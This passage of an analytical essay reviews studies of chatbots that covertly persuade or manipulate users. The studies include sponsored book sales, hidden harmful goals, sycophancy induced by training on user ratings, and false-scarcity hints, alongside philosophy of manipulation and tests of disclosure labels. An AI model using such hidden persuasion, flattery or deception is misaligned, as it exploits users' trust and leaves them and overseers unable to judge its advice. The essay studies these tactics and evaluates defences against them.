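| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

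Participants choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The researchers asked participants afterwards whether the shop had favoured any books, and if so, which ones. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias.

People chose sponsored books only 4.4 points more often with the neutral chatbot than with the search engine, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives little sign that people lower their guard merely because a chatbot is showing them the books. But people may not be very suspicious of search engines either, so this doesn't settle how a chatbot compares with a human bookseller, whom the experiment didn't include. The large increase came when the chatbot had a sales goal and could choose its words to suit that goal. Sponsored choices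 were 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Only 22.3% of people who used the openly persuasive chatbot without labels reported any bias, but 80.1% of the books they named as promoted were in fact sponsored. This is what we would expect if people could detect a sales pitch but weren't watching for one. The researchers asked about bias only after participants had made their choice, so some may have first thought about it when they read the question.

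The chatbot praised nearly all the sponsored books, but its success was more closely linked to how it played down the others. It added caveats to them or described them in a flat sentence or two, and on average it wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. These tactics are hard to notice, because a shopper may discount a glowing description but is less likely to wonder why a rival book got a dull one. The study didn't control which tactics the chatbot used, so the link between tactics and success may not be causal.

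Hiding the persuasion reduced the chatbot's sales of sponsored books by about a third and roughly halved the detection score. The chatbot still sold nearly twice as many sponsored books as the search engine. A company that is afraid of being caught might accept the lower sales to make detection less likely.

It is less clear that the shoppers were worse off. Sponsored books were no worse than the others on average, because the researchers had picked them at random. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and those who had used a persuasive chatbot kept their books about as often as everyone else. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5% of participants in the persuasion groups changed their minds and took the money. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. That seems too strong. About two thirds of participants across all the groups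 preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so they can't have been very attached to their choices.

### Hidden goals and manipulative tactics

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 participants imaginary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to respond to criticism at work. Each decision had one good option and three that were clearly harmful. For purchases, the harmful options were a product that showed signs of being a scam, one that exceeded the buyer's budget and one with a costly subscription.

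Participants rated the options, exchanged messages with an assistant based on GPT-4o, and then rated the options again. One group had a neutral assistant. A second group's assistant had a hidden goal: it earned 100 points for steering them to a particular harmful option and none if they chose the good one. A third group's assistant had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics.

In the purchase decisions, the assistants with a hidden goal moved participants to a harmful option about 60% of the time. The neutral assistant did so 28.3% of the time according to the paper's results section and 35.8% according to its abstract. The discrepancy is unexplained, but both figures are well below 60%. In the emotional decisions, the figures were about 42% with a hidden goal and 12.8% without.

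Most participants were still happy with the assistant. In the purchase decisions, 86.8% of those whose assistant had only a hidden goal found it helpful, compared with 97.5% of those with a neutral assistant. Sabour and colleagues did not ask about ulterior motives, but 13.2% of the hidden-goal group mentioned signs of one, as did 28.9% of those whose assistant also had the list of tactics. The tactics seem to have made the ulterior motive easier to notice without making the assistant more effective.

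These results probably overstate how easily people would accept bad advice in real life. Participants were shopping for an imaginary user's needs, and they only reported preferences rather than spending their own money. The assistants also had each participant's personality test results, which few shops have. Participants made a fair number of harmful choices even with the neutral assistant, so some of the options may have been confusing. The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it can't show that people were less guarded than they would have been with a salesperson. Participants who trusted AI more made harmful purchase decisions slightly more often, as the fourth premise predicts, but the link was weak and not statistically significant.

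*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger Google DeepMind test of the company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some of them discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, which had a covert goal. The model was instructed either to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, or not to deceive anyone. The rest of the participants read a set of cards that argued for one side.

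Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to count manipulative tactics in the policy conversations. The tactics appeared in 30.3% of the AI adviser's replies when it had been told to use them and in 8.8% when it hadn't. But the instruction made the adviser no better at changing people's opinions about policy or getting them to sign a petition. It did give the adviser some advantage in the investment and supplement conversations. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, and attacks on other groups with more. These are correlations, and the adviser may have used more of the tactics on people who were already resisting.

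The model influenced people most in finance, where both versions moved investment choices more than the cards did and made people more willing to stake a small bonus on those choices. It influenced them least in health, where the version told not to deceive did worse than the cards on one measure. The health cards presented their arguments as reviews from other people, which may have made them unusually convincing. Results from India differed from those in the other two countries on almost every measure.

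Akbulut and colleagues compared a conversation with the model against a set of cards, so a human arguing for the same investment might have done just as well. The people the model persuaded weren't necessarily harmed, since both options, a stable fund and a risky one, could be sensible choices.

In both the Sabour and the Akbulut experiments, giving the model a goal mattered more than giving it manipulative tactics. A bank that wants to sell its five-year plan may therefore only need to tell its chatbot to favour the plan. This takes little effort and gives customers fewer warning signs than the coupon and countdown clock that made viewers suspicious of human streamers. Outsiders can also exploit users' inattention. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that only 8.6% of 303 people noticed when an attacker had turned their AI assistant against them.

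### Advertising in chatbots

The experimenters assigned the chatbots' hidden goals. Whether commercial chatbots have similar goals matters for the argument's third premise, that deployers may have the same motives as salespeople.

Many deployers now earn money from advertisers. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* announced a plan to test ads in the chatbot. The test began in the US on 9 February, for adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that answers will remain "independent and unbiased" and that conversations will stay private. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August, ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year and ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads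 to 26 More Countries* reports that the company later had more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August, and offered ads in 83 countries.

The analytics firm Similarweb estimates that about 26% of ChatGPT's responses carry an ad, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*.

Google began testing ads in AI Mode, its conversational version of search, in May 2025. In October 2026 it extended them to ten more countries and, in the US, to follow-up questions (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). Google promised to label the ads clearly. Two weeks later, Rijo (2026) described one answer with four sponsored placements in *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows*.

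If the companies keep their promises, their current ads are more like the neutral chatbot in the bookshop experiment than the persuasive one. OpenAI puts a labelled ad below the answer and states that advertisers have no influence on the answer. The 61.2% of shoppers who chose sponsored books did so after the chatbot itself made the sales pitch, so that figure is not evidence of what ChatGPT's ads do today.

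Some planned formats come closer to that. The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* describes ads that users will be able to question before they buy. Mint's *OpenAI's ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days* reports that in August OpenAI also planned to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers. Business Today's *Google's Search growth slips to 12%* reports that Google is planning ads that respond to shoppers' questions and sponsored recommendations in AI-generated answers. A label can still mark such a recommendation, but the user can no longer skip the ad and read only the answer. Google has also found that sponsored products in AI Mode get more clicks than unsponsored ones. The ads may be relevant, as Google believes, or users may not be distinguishing much between the two.

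What users tell a chatbot can also affect which ads they see. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) says that OpenAI uses a language model to work out what a user wants over several turns of conversation. Google had kept ads away from people who connect apps such as email and photos to AI Mode, but Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence* reports that this is changing. Google won't base ads directly on a user's inbox, but it may use summaries and inferences drawn from it. It excludes sensitive categories such as health and religion from personalised advertising. A customer who has confided in a chatbot about layoffs at work could therefore see better-timed offers even if no advertiser reads the conversation.

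OpenAI's Sam Altman had earlier warned that it was easy to imagine a dystopian future in which ChatGPT tells people what to buy. Anthropic, a competitor, has kept ads out of its chatbot, and in *Claude is a space to think* it says it wants Claude to act "unambiguously in our users' interests". This is also a commercial position, and Mint notes that Anthropic made it the theme of its first Super Bowl campaign. A company funded by subscriptions still has a reason to keep people subscribing, even though it lacks an advertiser's reason to slant advice about savings plans.

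A chatbot owned by a seller can also serve that seller without showing any ads. Bank of America's assistant Erica had served nearly 50 million users by August 2025, according to the bank's figures, cited by Greubel and colleagues. Erica chooses from prepared responses, so it can't improvise a sales pitch as GPT-5 mini did, but newer assistants can. Greubel and colleagues also cite a survey in which 43% of 836 British investors said they would use AI when deciding where to invest.

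The companies' statements show that many deployers have something to sell, but not that their chatbots' answers are slanted. Greubel and colleagues mention tests in which commercial incentives led language models to favour more expensive sponsored products, so such slanting is possible. They also cite field research in which insurance agents on commission recommended policies that were strictly worse than the alternatives. Even a slanted chatbot might therefore be no worse than the broker it replaces.

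## When exploiting trust in machines counts as manipulation

Customers could have a complaint about a slanted chatbot that they don't have about an equally slanted broker, which is that the bank took advantage of their belief that machines have no motives. Benefiting from that belief can't be wrong in itself, since a bank with an honest chatbot benefits from it too. Whether the complaint is justified depends on what separates manipulation from fair influence, and philosophers disagree about that. Four cases bring out the disagreement:

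- A shopping assistant recommends a sponsor's blender. Everything it writes is true, but it mentions that the rival blender is noisy and leaves out the short guarantee on the sponsor's.
- A chatbot praises a user's weak business plan. Its developers trained it on users' ratings, and users gave high ratings to praise. Nobody meant it to flatter.
- A health app announces in a clinical tone that today's target is a 40-minute walk. Its designers chose the number because it gets people moving, but users take it for a medical calculation.
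- A broker on commission reads from a tablet that "the system" recommends the five-year plan, hoping that the customer will believe a computer more readily than a broker.

### Influence that people cannot see

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They count influence as covert if people aren't conscious of it and couldn't easily become so. Manipulation may cost people money, but Susser and colleagues think the deeper harm is to their autonomy. Unlike someone who gives in to a threat, a person under a hidden influence doesn't know why they are acting as they are and takes the decision for their own.

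This account fits the worry about machines well, because a customer who never thinks of the bank behind a chatbot cannot allow for the bank's interest in a sale, as they could with a broker they knew wanted one.

However, some manipulation is visible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the examples of nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure. Defenders of the hidden-influence account reply that people who notice such tactics were not manipulated but either coerced or acting on a bad reason. That seems strained, since a teenager who nags for a new phone hardly coerces anyone. Other philosophers hold that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. That doesn't explain the teenager's case, where the intention is obvious, but it fits machines that sell products rather well. *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that exaggerating a product's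 advantages probably works best on people who think they are getting objective advice.

It is also unclear how much people must fail to understand before an influence counts as hidden. Hardly anyone knows how a language model produces its replies, so under a strict standard every chatbot would count as manipulative. A defender can answer that people don't need to know how the influence works as long as the assumptions they rely on are true. Smokers who see a gruesome photograph on a cigarette packet know roughly who put it there and why, even if they know nothing about the psychology of disgust. Similarly, the bank's customer doesn't need to understand language models, but does need to be right about whether the bank told its model to favour the bank's own plan.

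### Influence that leaves people mistaken

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't fit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. A guilt trip counts as manipulation even when its target sees through it, because the guilt is excessive. In the chatbot's case, the faulty attitude could be the belief that the adviser has no stake in the decision, or just an unwarranted feeling of safety.

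Philosophers who take this approach disagree about whether the attitude must really be faulty or only faulty in the manipulator's opinion. In the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, a chatbot promoted one of two funds regardless of which was better for the investor. If the attitude must really be faulty, a bank that used such a chatbot would manipulate only the customers whom its fund didn't suit, even though it treated all customers alike. If the attitude only has to be faulty in the bank's opinion, a bank that never checked which fund was better wouldn't be manipulating any of them.

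Neither result seems right. Michael Klenk's proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, does better. Klenk holds that manipulators are negligent because they use a method of influence without caring whether it shows people any reason to comply. On this view, a bank that tells its chatbot to promote the same fund to everyone is negligent toward every customer, including those who happen to get the right fund.

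Noggle's early account does not easily explain pressure, because nagging can work without causing a false belief or misplaced emotion. In 2025 he replied that people who yield to pressure make a different kind of mistake by acting against their own better judgement. But a parent who buys a nagging child a phone to get some peace may have judged correctly that peace is worth the price. This problem matters less for machines, because their good reputation reassures people rather than wearing them down.

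### Manipulation without a manipulator

These accounts were written with people in mind, and they usually assume that someone intends the influence. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, wanted to include systems that manipulate without their designers intending it. They describe four dimensions that a definition could use:

- *Incentive*: the system earns more reward in training if it changes people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
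- *Intent*: we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective.
- *Covertness*: people are unaware, to some degree, of how the system is trying to change them.
- *Harm*: people end up worse off than they would have been without the system's action.

Researchers can look for an incentive to manipulate by drawing a diagram of causes and effects and checking whether any path from the system's actions to its reward runs through the user. For example, a video site's recommendations may change what a viewer enjoys and therefore what they click on next week, and the system's reward depends on those clicks. A system may never learn to act on such an incentive, and manipulation can also happen by chance without one. Carroll and colleagues still expect incentives to account for much of the manipulation that systems learn, so developers have good reason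 to remove them.

Requiring intent is meant to separate a systematic pattern from an accident. One test that Carroll and colleagues discuss is adapted from criminal law. Under this test, a system intends a result if it could have acted differently, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The flattering chatbot could have criticised the business plan, so it meets the first condition. But to learn whether it foresees the effect of its praise, researchers would have to examine the model's internal workings, and they have no agreed way to do so. Yet if the definition left out intent, a system that tries a harmful trick once while exploring at random would count as a manipulator.

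Whether a system harms its users depends on what it is compared with. The hypothetical assistant with sponsored answers helped its users compared with having no assistant, but harmed them compared with an assistant that gave equally good answers to the sponsored questions and the rest. When a system changes users' political opinions or tastes, people disagree even about what counts as better.

Carroll and colleagues leave these problems open and recommend precautions in the meantime. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, take a similarly practical view of covertness. In their view, more covertness generally means more manipulation, so it is a useful warning sign, but a regulator who defined manipulation by covertness would sometimes misjudge cases.

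### Honest reasons and exploited shortcuts

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes manipulation, which works without people's full awareness or understanding, from rational persuasion, after which people authentically endorse what they come to believe. It adds that researchers disagree about where to draw the line in practice.

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, give more detailed definitions. What an AI system writes is rationally persuasive if it is likely to change people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to change them

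1. by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts) or by misrepresenting information,
2. in ways likely to subvert or degrade their decision-making.

Neither definition requires anyone to intend the effect. Harm doesn't distinguish the two either, since honest persuasion can also cause harm. In one example, someone follows good advice and gives a child a nutritious meal, but the child turns out to be allergic to it.

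The machine heuristic is one of these shortcuts, so the definition applies fairly directly to the reputation of machines. Customers who accept the chatbot's interest calculations without checking are using the heuristic, and the bank benefits, but their decisions are no worse if the calculations are right. The bank manipulates them when it relies on the same habit to get them to accept a slanted recommendation.

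Interviewers know that job applicants dress up and can allow for it, but few customers suspect that a bank might give its chatbot a plain, mechanical style to lower their guard. This difference matters because wearing a suit to an interview also exploits a shortcut, since one day's clothes reveal little about how someone works, yet it would be odd to call the applicant a manipulator. Without that difference, a critic could object that this account still covers too much, and a bank could argue that it has merely dressed its chatbot to look impartial.

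Another difficulty is that real persuaders mix methods. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites sound research on exercise and also shames clients about their bodies, and they admit that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice. We can often avoid this problem by judging each remark separately, but not when every remark is fair and only the selection of remarks misleads.

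### Trusting the machine or the people behind it

Philosophers also disagree about whether anyone can trust a machine at all. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* traces the standard view to Annette Baier, who distinguished trust from reliance. Imagine a lecturer who leaves for class when a colleague walks past at five to twelve every day. If the colleague stays at home one day, the lecturer may be disappointed but has no grounds for complaint. If the colleague had promised to knock and didn't, the lecturer could feel betrayed. Baier takes the possibility of betrayal as the sign of trust, which rules out trusting objects because they can't betray anyone.

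On this view, people can rely on a bridge but can't trust it, and what they call trust in the bridge is trust in its engineers and inspectors. Sanford Goldberg likewise explains anger at a broken phone as anger at the company that made it. If Baier and Goldberg are right, their view easily explains the argument's third premise, that lower suspicion of machines would be unwarranted. Customers who relax because a bank's chatbot has no motives are assessing the chatbot when they need to decide whether to trust the bank.

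Katherine Hawley adds that trusting people means relying on them to keep a commitment. OpenAI has promised that advertising won't influence ChatGPT's answers, so users who rely on that promise could rightly feel betrayed if OpenAI broke it. On this view, a bank that never promised impartial advice could disappoint its customers but not betray them. This seems too lenient on the bank if it knows its customers assume the advice is impartial and profits from their mistake.

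Nguyen argues that people can have another form of trust, even in objects, which consists of not questioning that something will do its job. The attitude has two layers. A climber who trusts a rope accepts without deliberation that it will hold, and tends to brush aside doubts about it. A nervous beginner halfway up the wall relies on the rope just as much, but doesn't yet trust it. People need this attitude because they can't check everything, and it lets them use outside objects almost as they use their own memory. Nguyen thinks this explains why people feel betrayed by a failing memory, or by the ground in an earthquake, but only annoyed by a shelf that collapses.

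Unquestioning trust is close to the opposite of guard, and it involves a different error by the customer. The customer may know that the bank profits from the savings plan but not think about it while reading the chatbot's reply. This fits Hwang and colleagues' finding that a reminder of the company reduced an AI assistant's advantage. It may also explain why people rate chatbots poorly and still follow their advice. Nguyen imagines a memory researcher who doubts human memory in general but never doubts what she had for breakfast. A user could likewise tell a pollster that chatbots are unreliable and then accept each answer without questioning it.

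If this is right, the deployer's motives are not enough to show that lower suspicion is unwarranted, as the third premise claims they are. Customers who stop doubting the chatbot's answers about exchange rates go wrong only if they also stop doubting what it says about savings plans. Nguyen also warns that companies can change a trusted technology without its users knowing. If the bank rewrites the chatbot's instructions overnight, a habit that was reasonable the day before may no longer be warranted.

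Many philosophers find it bizarre to say that the ground betrayed someone, and would say that trust in manufactured objects is trust in their makers. Nguyen replies that a climber has to decide whether to trust a particular rope after years of wear, and the manufacturer's good intentions don't settle that. Also, the makers of machine-learning systems often don't fully understand or control them. This second point is weaker when a bank writes its chatbot's sales instructions itself.

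A rope can't wrong anyone either, so unquestioning trust explains how customers become vulnerable better than it explains who is to blame. Nguyen can accept this, having proposed unquestioning trust as an addition to trust in people, not a replacement. Donati (2025) also looks for a middle position, arguing that trust in autonomous systems is neither simply misplaced nor the same as genuine trust between people.

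### How the accounts judge the four cases

The table applies the four dimensions from Carroll and colleagues to the people involved as well as the systems.

| Case | Incentive | Intent | What is hidden | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping assistant | The sponsor's fee | The retailer's | The sponsor and the missing facts | Shoppers better off with the rival blender |
| Flattering chatbot | Users' ratings in training | No person's; the system's is uncertain | Why it praises | Users who act on the praise |
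| Health app | More exercise | The designers' | Where the number came from | Usually nobody |
| Broker with a tablet | The commission | The broker's | Who set up the system, and how | Customers whom the plan doesn't suit |

**The shopping assistant.** True statements can mislead, so the retailer can't defend the assistant just by pointing out that every sentence is true. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane talks about recent crashes, all of them real. The retailer can also point out that any assistant has to leave something out, but it has done so on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example: passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle a man to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. A "Sponsored" label would reveal the retailer's motive,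 but shoppers still wouldn't know about the short guarantee. This may partly explain why labels protected people so little in the bookshop experiment.

Most of the accounts therefore count this as manipulation. The exception is the version of the trickery account that requires the attitude to be actually faulty. On that version, the retailer would not be manipulating the shopper whenever the sponsor's blender happened to be the best one for them.

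The accounts disagree most sharply about the flattering chatbot. Noggle's theory, which *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) calls influencer-centred, requires an agent who influences someone intentionally. Under the definition from El-Sayed and colleagues, the chatbot's praise is manipulative if it is likely to work by exploiting a weakness and to make the user's decision worse.

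*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several places to look for the missing intention: the designers, the product, the user, or the foreseeable effects. The last resembles negligence in law and seems the most promising. Bengio and colleagues warn that current training methods may reward models for manipulating users. A company that knows this, trains on ratings anyway and never checks for flattery can't call the result an accident. The same verdict follows from Marcia Baron's view that human manipulators need not be aware of any intent to manipulate, as long as they pursue an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. The first developer to discover the problem was perhaps only unlucky, but developers who already know about it can't use that excuse.

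The health app probably benefits its users, so it would not count as manipulative under an account based on harm. It is still manipulative under the hidden-influence account, because users follow a number without knowing why it is there. It is also manipulative under the trickery account if users believe that the number is a medical calculation.

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong on balance. A common view is that it is wrong to some extent but that other considerations can outweigh this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and whose friend uses a manipulative tactic to prevent it. The friend may be right to do so, though an honest method would have been better. By this standard the app is hard to defend, because its designers could be honest and say that they chose the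 target to motivate the user. People willingly sign up for coaching and weight-loss programmes that push them, and Carroll and colleagues note that people can consent to influence.

If the target stopped working once users knew this, the designers would face the same choice as the makers of the scale that shows a girl a false weight. The designers' position would be a little better because the app's number isn't false, but they would still depend on users misunderstanding that number.

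The case of the broker with a tablet falls outside the main concern of Carroll and colleagues, who concentrate on systems that manipulate without human intent. El-Sayed and colleagues do cover people who use an AI system's words verbatim to persuade others.

The customer is on guard because they know the broker wants a sale. The broker can use the tablet to get around this, since the customer may question whatever the broker says but accept what appears on the screen. If Baier is right, the screen shouldn't change anything, because the customer still has to decide whether to trust the broker and the bank. The University of Cambridge's *What is trust in technology?* describes a similar tactic on a larger scale, in which an agency uses an algorithm as a "pseudo-objective justification" for a policy it already favours.

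Reading out a recommendation isn't manipulative in itself. The system may have compared every plan on the market, and the customer would want to know the result. On most accounts, a broker who sincerely believes the system is impartial isn't a manipulator either, though the bank that configured it to favour its own plan may be. Much depends on whether the broker would also have read out a recommendation for a rival bank's plan. If not, the broker is choosing among true statements according to who pays, as the shopping assistant does.

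## Labels and warnings that might restore suspicion

Three kinds of notice might put customers back on guard, whether a company adds them voluntarily or a regulator requires them. An *identity label* states that the user is dealing with an AI. A *sponsorship disclosure* states that someone gains financially from a recommendation. An *intent disclosure* states what the deployer has told the system to make the user think or do. Someone who opens a bank's chatbot already knows that it is a machine and could probably guess that the bank profits from its savings plans, but cannot see the chatbot's instructions.

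### Showing people the instructions

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr compared an identity label with an intent disclosure. They ran the experiment in the last week of July 2026, just before an EU rule on identity labels took effect. Each of 1,500 UK adults rated one of 60 policies, discussed it with a chatbot for two to six rounds, and then rated it again. The researchers instructed the chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, to win support for the policy with facts and evidence without revealing this goal. They presented the conversation to everyone as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

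One group saw no notice. A second group saw a card with the EU's official "AI generated" badge before the chat, and a banner during it. The third group's card had the same badge, plus a warning that the chatbot had instructions to change the participant's opinion and not to disclose this. The warning included the position the chatbot would argue for and a quote from its instructions. Both cards stayed on screen for at least ten seconds. The chatbot had no information about which notice a participant had seen, so it could not adapt to it.

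| Notice | Average shift towards the policy (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| Identity label | 13.1 points |
| Identity label and intent disclosure | 6.3 points |

The identity label made almost no difference, and any effect was probably no larger than about two points in either direction. The intent disclosure reduced the chatbot's influence by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). The estimated effect was a reduction for all 60 policies.

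Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, but few learned anything new from it. In all three groups, 98–99% of participants recognised that they had talked to an AI, and almost 30% of those who had seen no label thought they remembered one. An identity label can matter a great deal when people would otherwise assume they are talking to a human, as in the telephone sales experiment by Luo and colleagues, where it eliminated most of the sales.

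Participants who saw the intent disclosure were more aware afterwards that the chatbot had been trying to persuade them, scoring 0.71 points higher on a seven-point measure of persuasion knowledge than people who saw only the label. They also looked harder for flaws in its arguments, and 15.5% openly disagreed with it in the chat, compared with about 7% in each of the other groups. They found it colder and more manipulative but were not significantly angrier. This reaction is close to the one Friestad and Wright describe in a customer who realises that a broker's family story is a sales tactic.

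The experiment strongly supports the fourth premise, that lower suspicion makes people easier to influence. Everyone talked to the same machine with the same instructions, and the opinions of those who knew its purpose changed about half as much. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured suspicion after measuring opinions, so they can't show that suspicion caused the difference.

The disclosure also left about half of the chatbot's influence intact, partly because only 79% of those who saw it could recall it correctly. For people who did take it in, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate a reduction of about 8.6 points, which would still leave a third of the effect.

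They also point out several limits. They chose policies on which chatbots had already been persuasive, and tested only one model with one style of argument. Participants had to complete two rounds of chat, whereas people targeted by a real campaign could ignore it as soon as they saw the notice. People may also get used to such notices and stop reading them. Disclosure also depends on deployers writing the notices honestly.

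### Warning people about flattery

A company can't always show users an instruction. A chatbot that learned to flatter in training has no such instruction to quote, but the company can still warn users about the habit. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this with 2,610 people. (A sycophantic system is one that flatters its users and agrees with them even when they are wrong.)

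Each participant discussed a real conflict from their own life with a version of GPT-4o, for instance one in which they had excluded someone. The researchers had told the model to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw no banner above the chat, and others saw one of three:

- the chatbot is an AI, not a human;
- it is an AI and may agree with you even when you are wrong;
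- the same warning, with a statement that this has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The first banner had no measurable effect. The two stronger warnings reduced people's trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and their rating of its objectivity by 0.11. People were also a little less inclined to use it again. But they remained about as sure that they had been in the right, and were no more willing to apologise or make amends.

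The gap between opinion and influence may be narrower than the title suggests. The stronger warnings reduced people's belief that they had been right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, close to the 0.11 for objectivity. Unlike the objectivity result, these reductions were not statistically significant, but they could be as large as 0.2, more than the 0.15 that Ibrahim and colleagues had chosen in advance as the smallest effect worth detecting. The warnings may therefore have had a small protective effect that the experiment did not detect, though it would be much weaker than the effect of showing people a political chatbot's instructions.

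Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood, and the warnings did not change that feeling. People may also have assumed that the warning applied to users more gullible than themselves. Suspicion of a flatterer may be harder to act on than suspicion of a political campaign, because people have to consider giving up an opinion they like rather than simply keeping the one they already had.

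### Flagging tactics and training users

A notice at the start of a conversation is easy to forget. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that annotates the conversation as it happens. They asked 488 Americans to seek advice from a chatbot that was secretly trying to move them towards a harmful belief. When people asked about managing money, for example, it nudged them towards risky decisions.

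About half the participants used the interface, called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice in the middle of the screen warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Participants could open a tagged reply to see the phrase highlighted, the tactic named, and its possible hidden aim explained.

Participants moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the harmful belief without the interface, but only 3.3 points with it. With the interface, they also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, rating them 3.5 out of 7 instead of 5.0. Yet they seldom confronted the chatbot, so people can apparently discount advice without telling the adviser. They challenged its motives in fewer than 5% of their messages, argued with its claims in 28%, and went along without any resistance in about 40%.

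DISARM relied on information that ordinary users and regulators don't have. The researchers made the chatbot plan each reply in advance, including any tactic and hidden aim, and the interface used this plan. They had also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, but two human annotators agreed with each other only moderately, and a language model's judgments hardly matched theirs. Companies could build such an interface for their own chatbots, but those with dishonest chatbots would not want to.

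Smith and colleagues tested the interface only as a whole and only with a harmful chatbot. Calling an honest adviser manipulative might have reduced its influence just as much. People who have just read that a chatbot is manipulating them may also be embarrassed to report that it changed their minds. That could have inflated the effects of both DISARM and the political intent disclosure.

Training users has the advantage of not needing the deployer's cooperation. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people played the part of a language model. They guessed the next word in a sentence, imitated sample answers, and chose between replies to earn a higher reward. These tasks are simplified versions of the stages of training a real model. A control group watched a video about the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then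 talked to one of three chatbots. The first asked for a donation to a children's charity, the second tried to get money from them for no particular cause, and the third recommended hotels, favouring some marked "Featured".

The tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half of the participants would otherwise have given in, about 37% would do so after the tutorial. The true reduction in odds could be from 4% to 65%, and participants knew they wouldn't really have to pay. It is also unclear why the tutorial worked. It raised people's ratings of their own knowledge about AI, but those ratings didn't predict who resisted, and trust in AI fell by similar amounts after the tutorial and the video.

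The tutorial seems to have made people more resistant without making them much more discerning, since it lowered the success rate of the charity's chatbot too. Fan and colleagues see an encouraging sign that people could still recognise ethical persuasion in the hotel results, where trained participants rated the chatbot as more truthful than untrained ones did (6.2 against 5.3 out of 7). But that chatbot was quietly steering people towards featured hotels and often implied that rooms were scarce, so the higher rating could equally be a mistake.

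### Why disclosing a financial interest did so little

The political disclosure and DISARM worked, but in the experiments on shopping and investing, "Sponsored" labels on e-books and news of a bank's bonus hardly changed what people chose. These results are hard to reconcile. The four experiments used different scales, but we can compare them roughly by the share of the chatbot's influence that each notice removed.

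| Notice | Influence without it | Reduction | Share removed | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political chatbot's instructions | 13.1 points | 6.8 points | 52% | 34% to 71% |
| Flags on manipulative replies | 15.3 points | 12.0 points | 78% | 52% to 106% |
| Warning and labels on sponsored e-books | 34.4 points | 5.7 points | 17% | −3% to 36% |
| Bank's bonus, when its chatbot promoted the worse fund | 29.3 points | 0.8 points | 3% | −24% to 29% |

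For the e-books, influence is the increase in sponsored choices compared with a chatbot that described every book neutrally. For the funds, it is the drop in correct choices compared with no advice. The margins leave out the uncertainty in the first column's figures, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. Salvi and colleagues also tested the labels about two weeks after the unlabelled chatbot, with different participants, so that comparison is less reliable than one within a single experiment. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

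Greubel and colleagues didn't tell investors which fund earned the bank its bonus, so even suspicious investors didn't know which fund to avoid. This could explain the fund result but not the e-book result, because a label marked each sponsored e-book.

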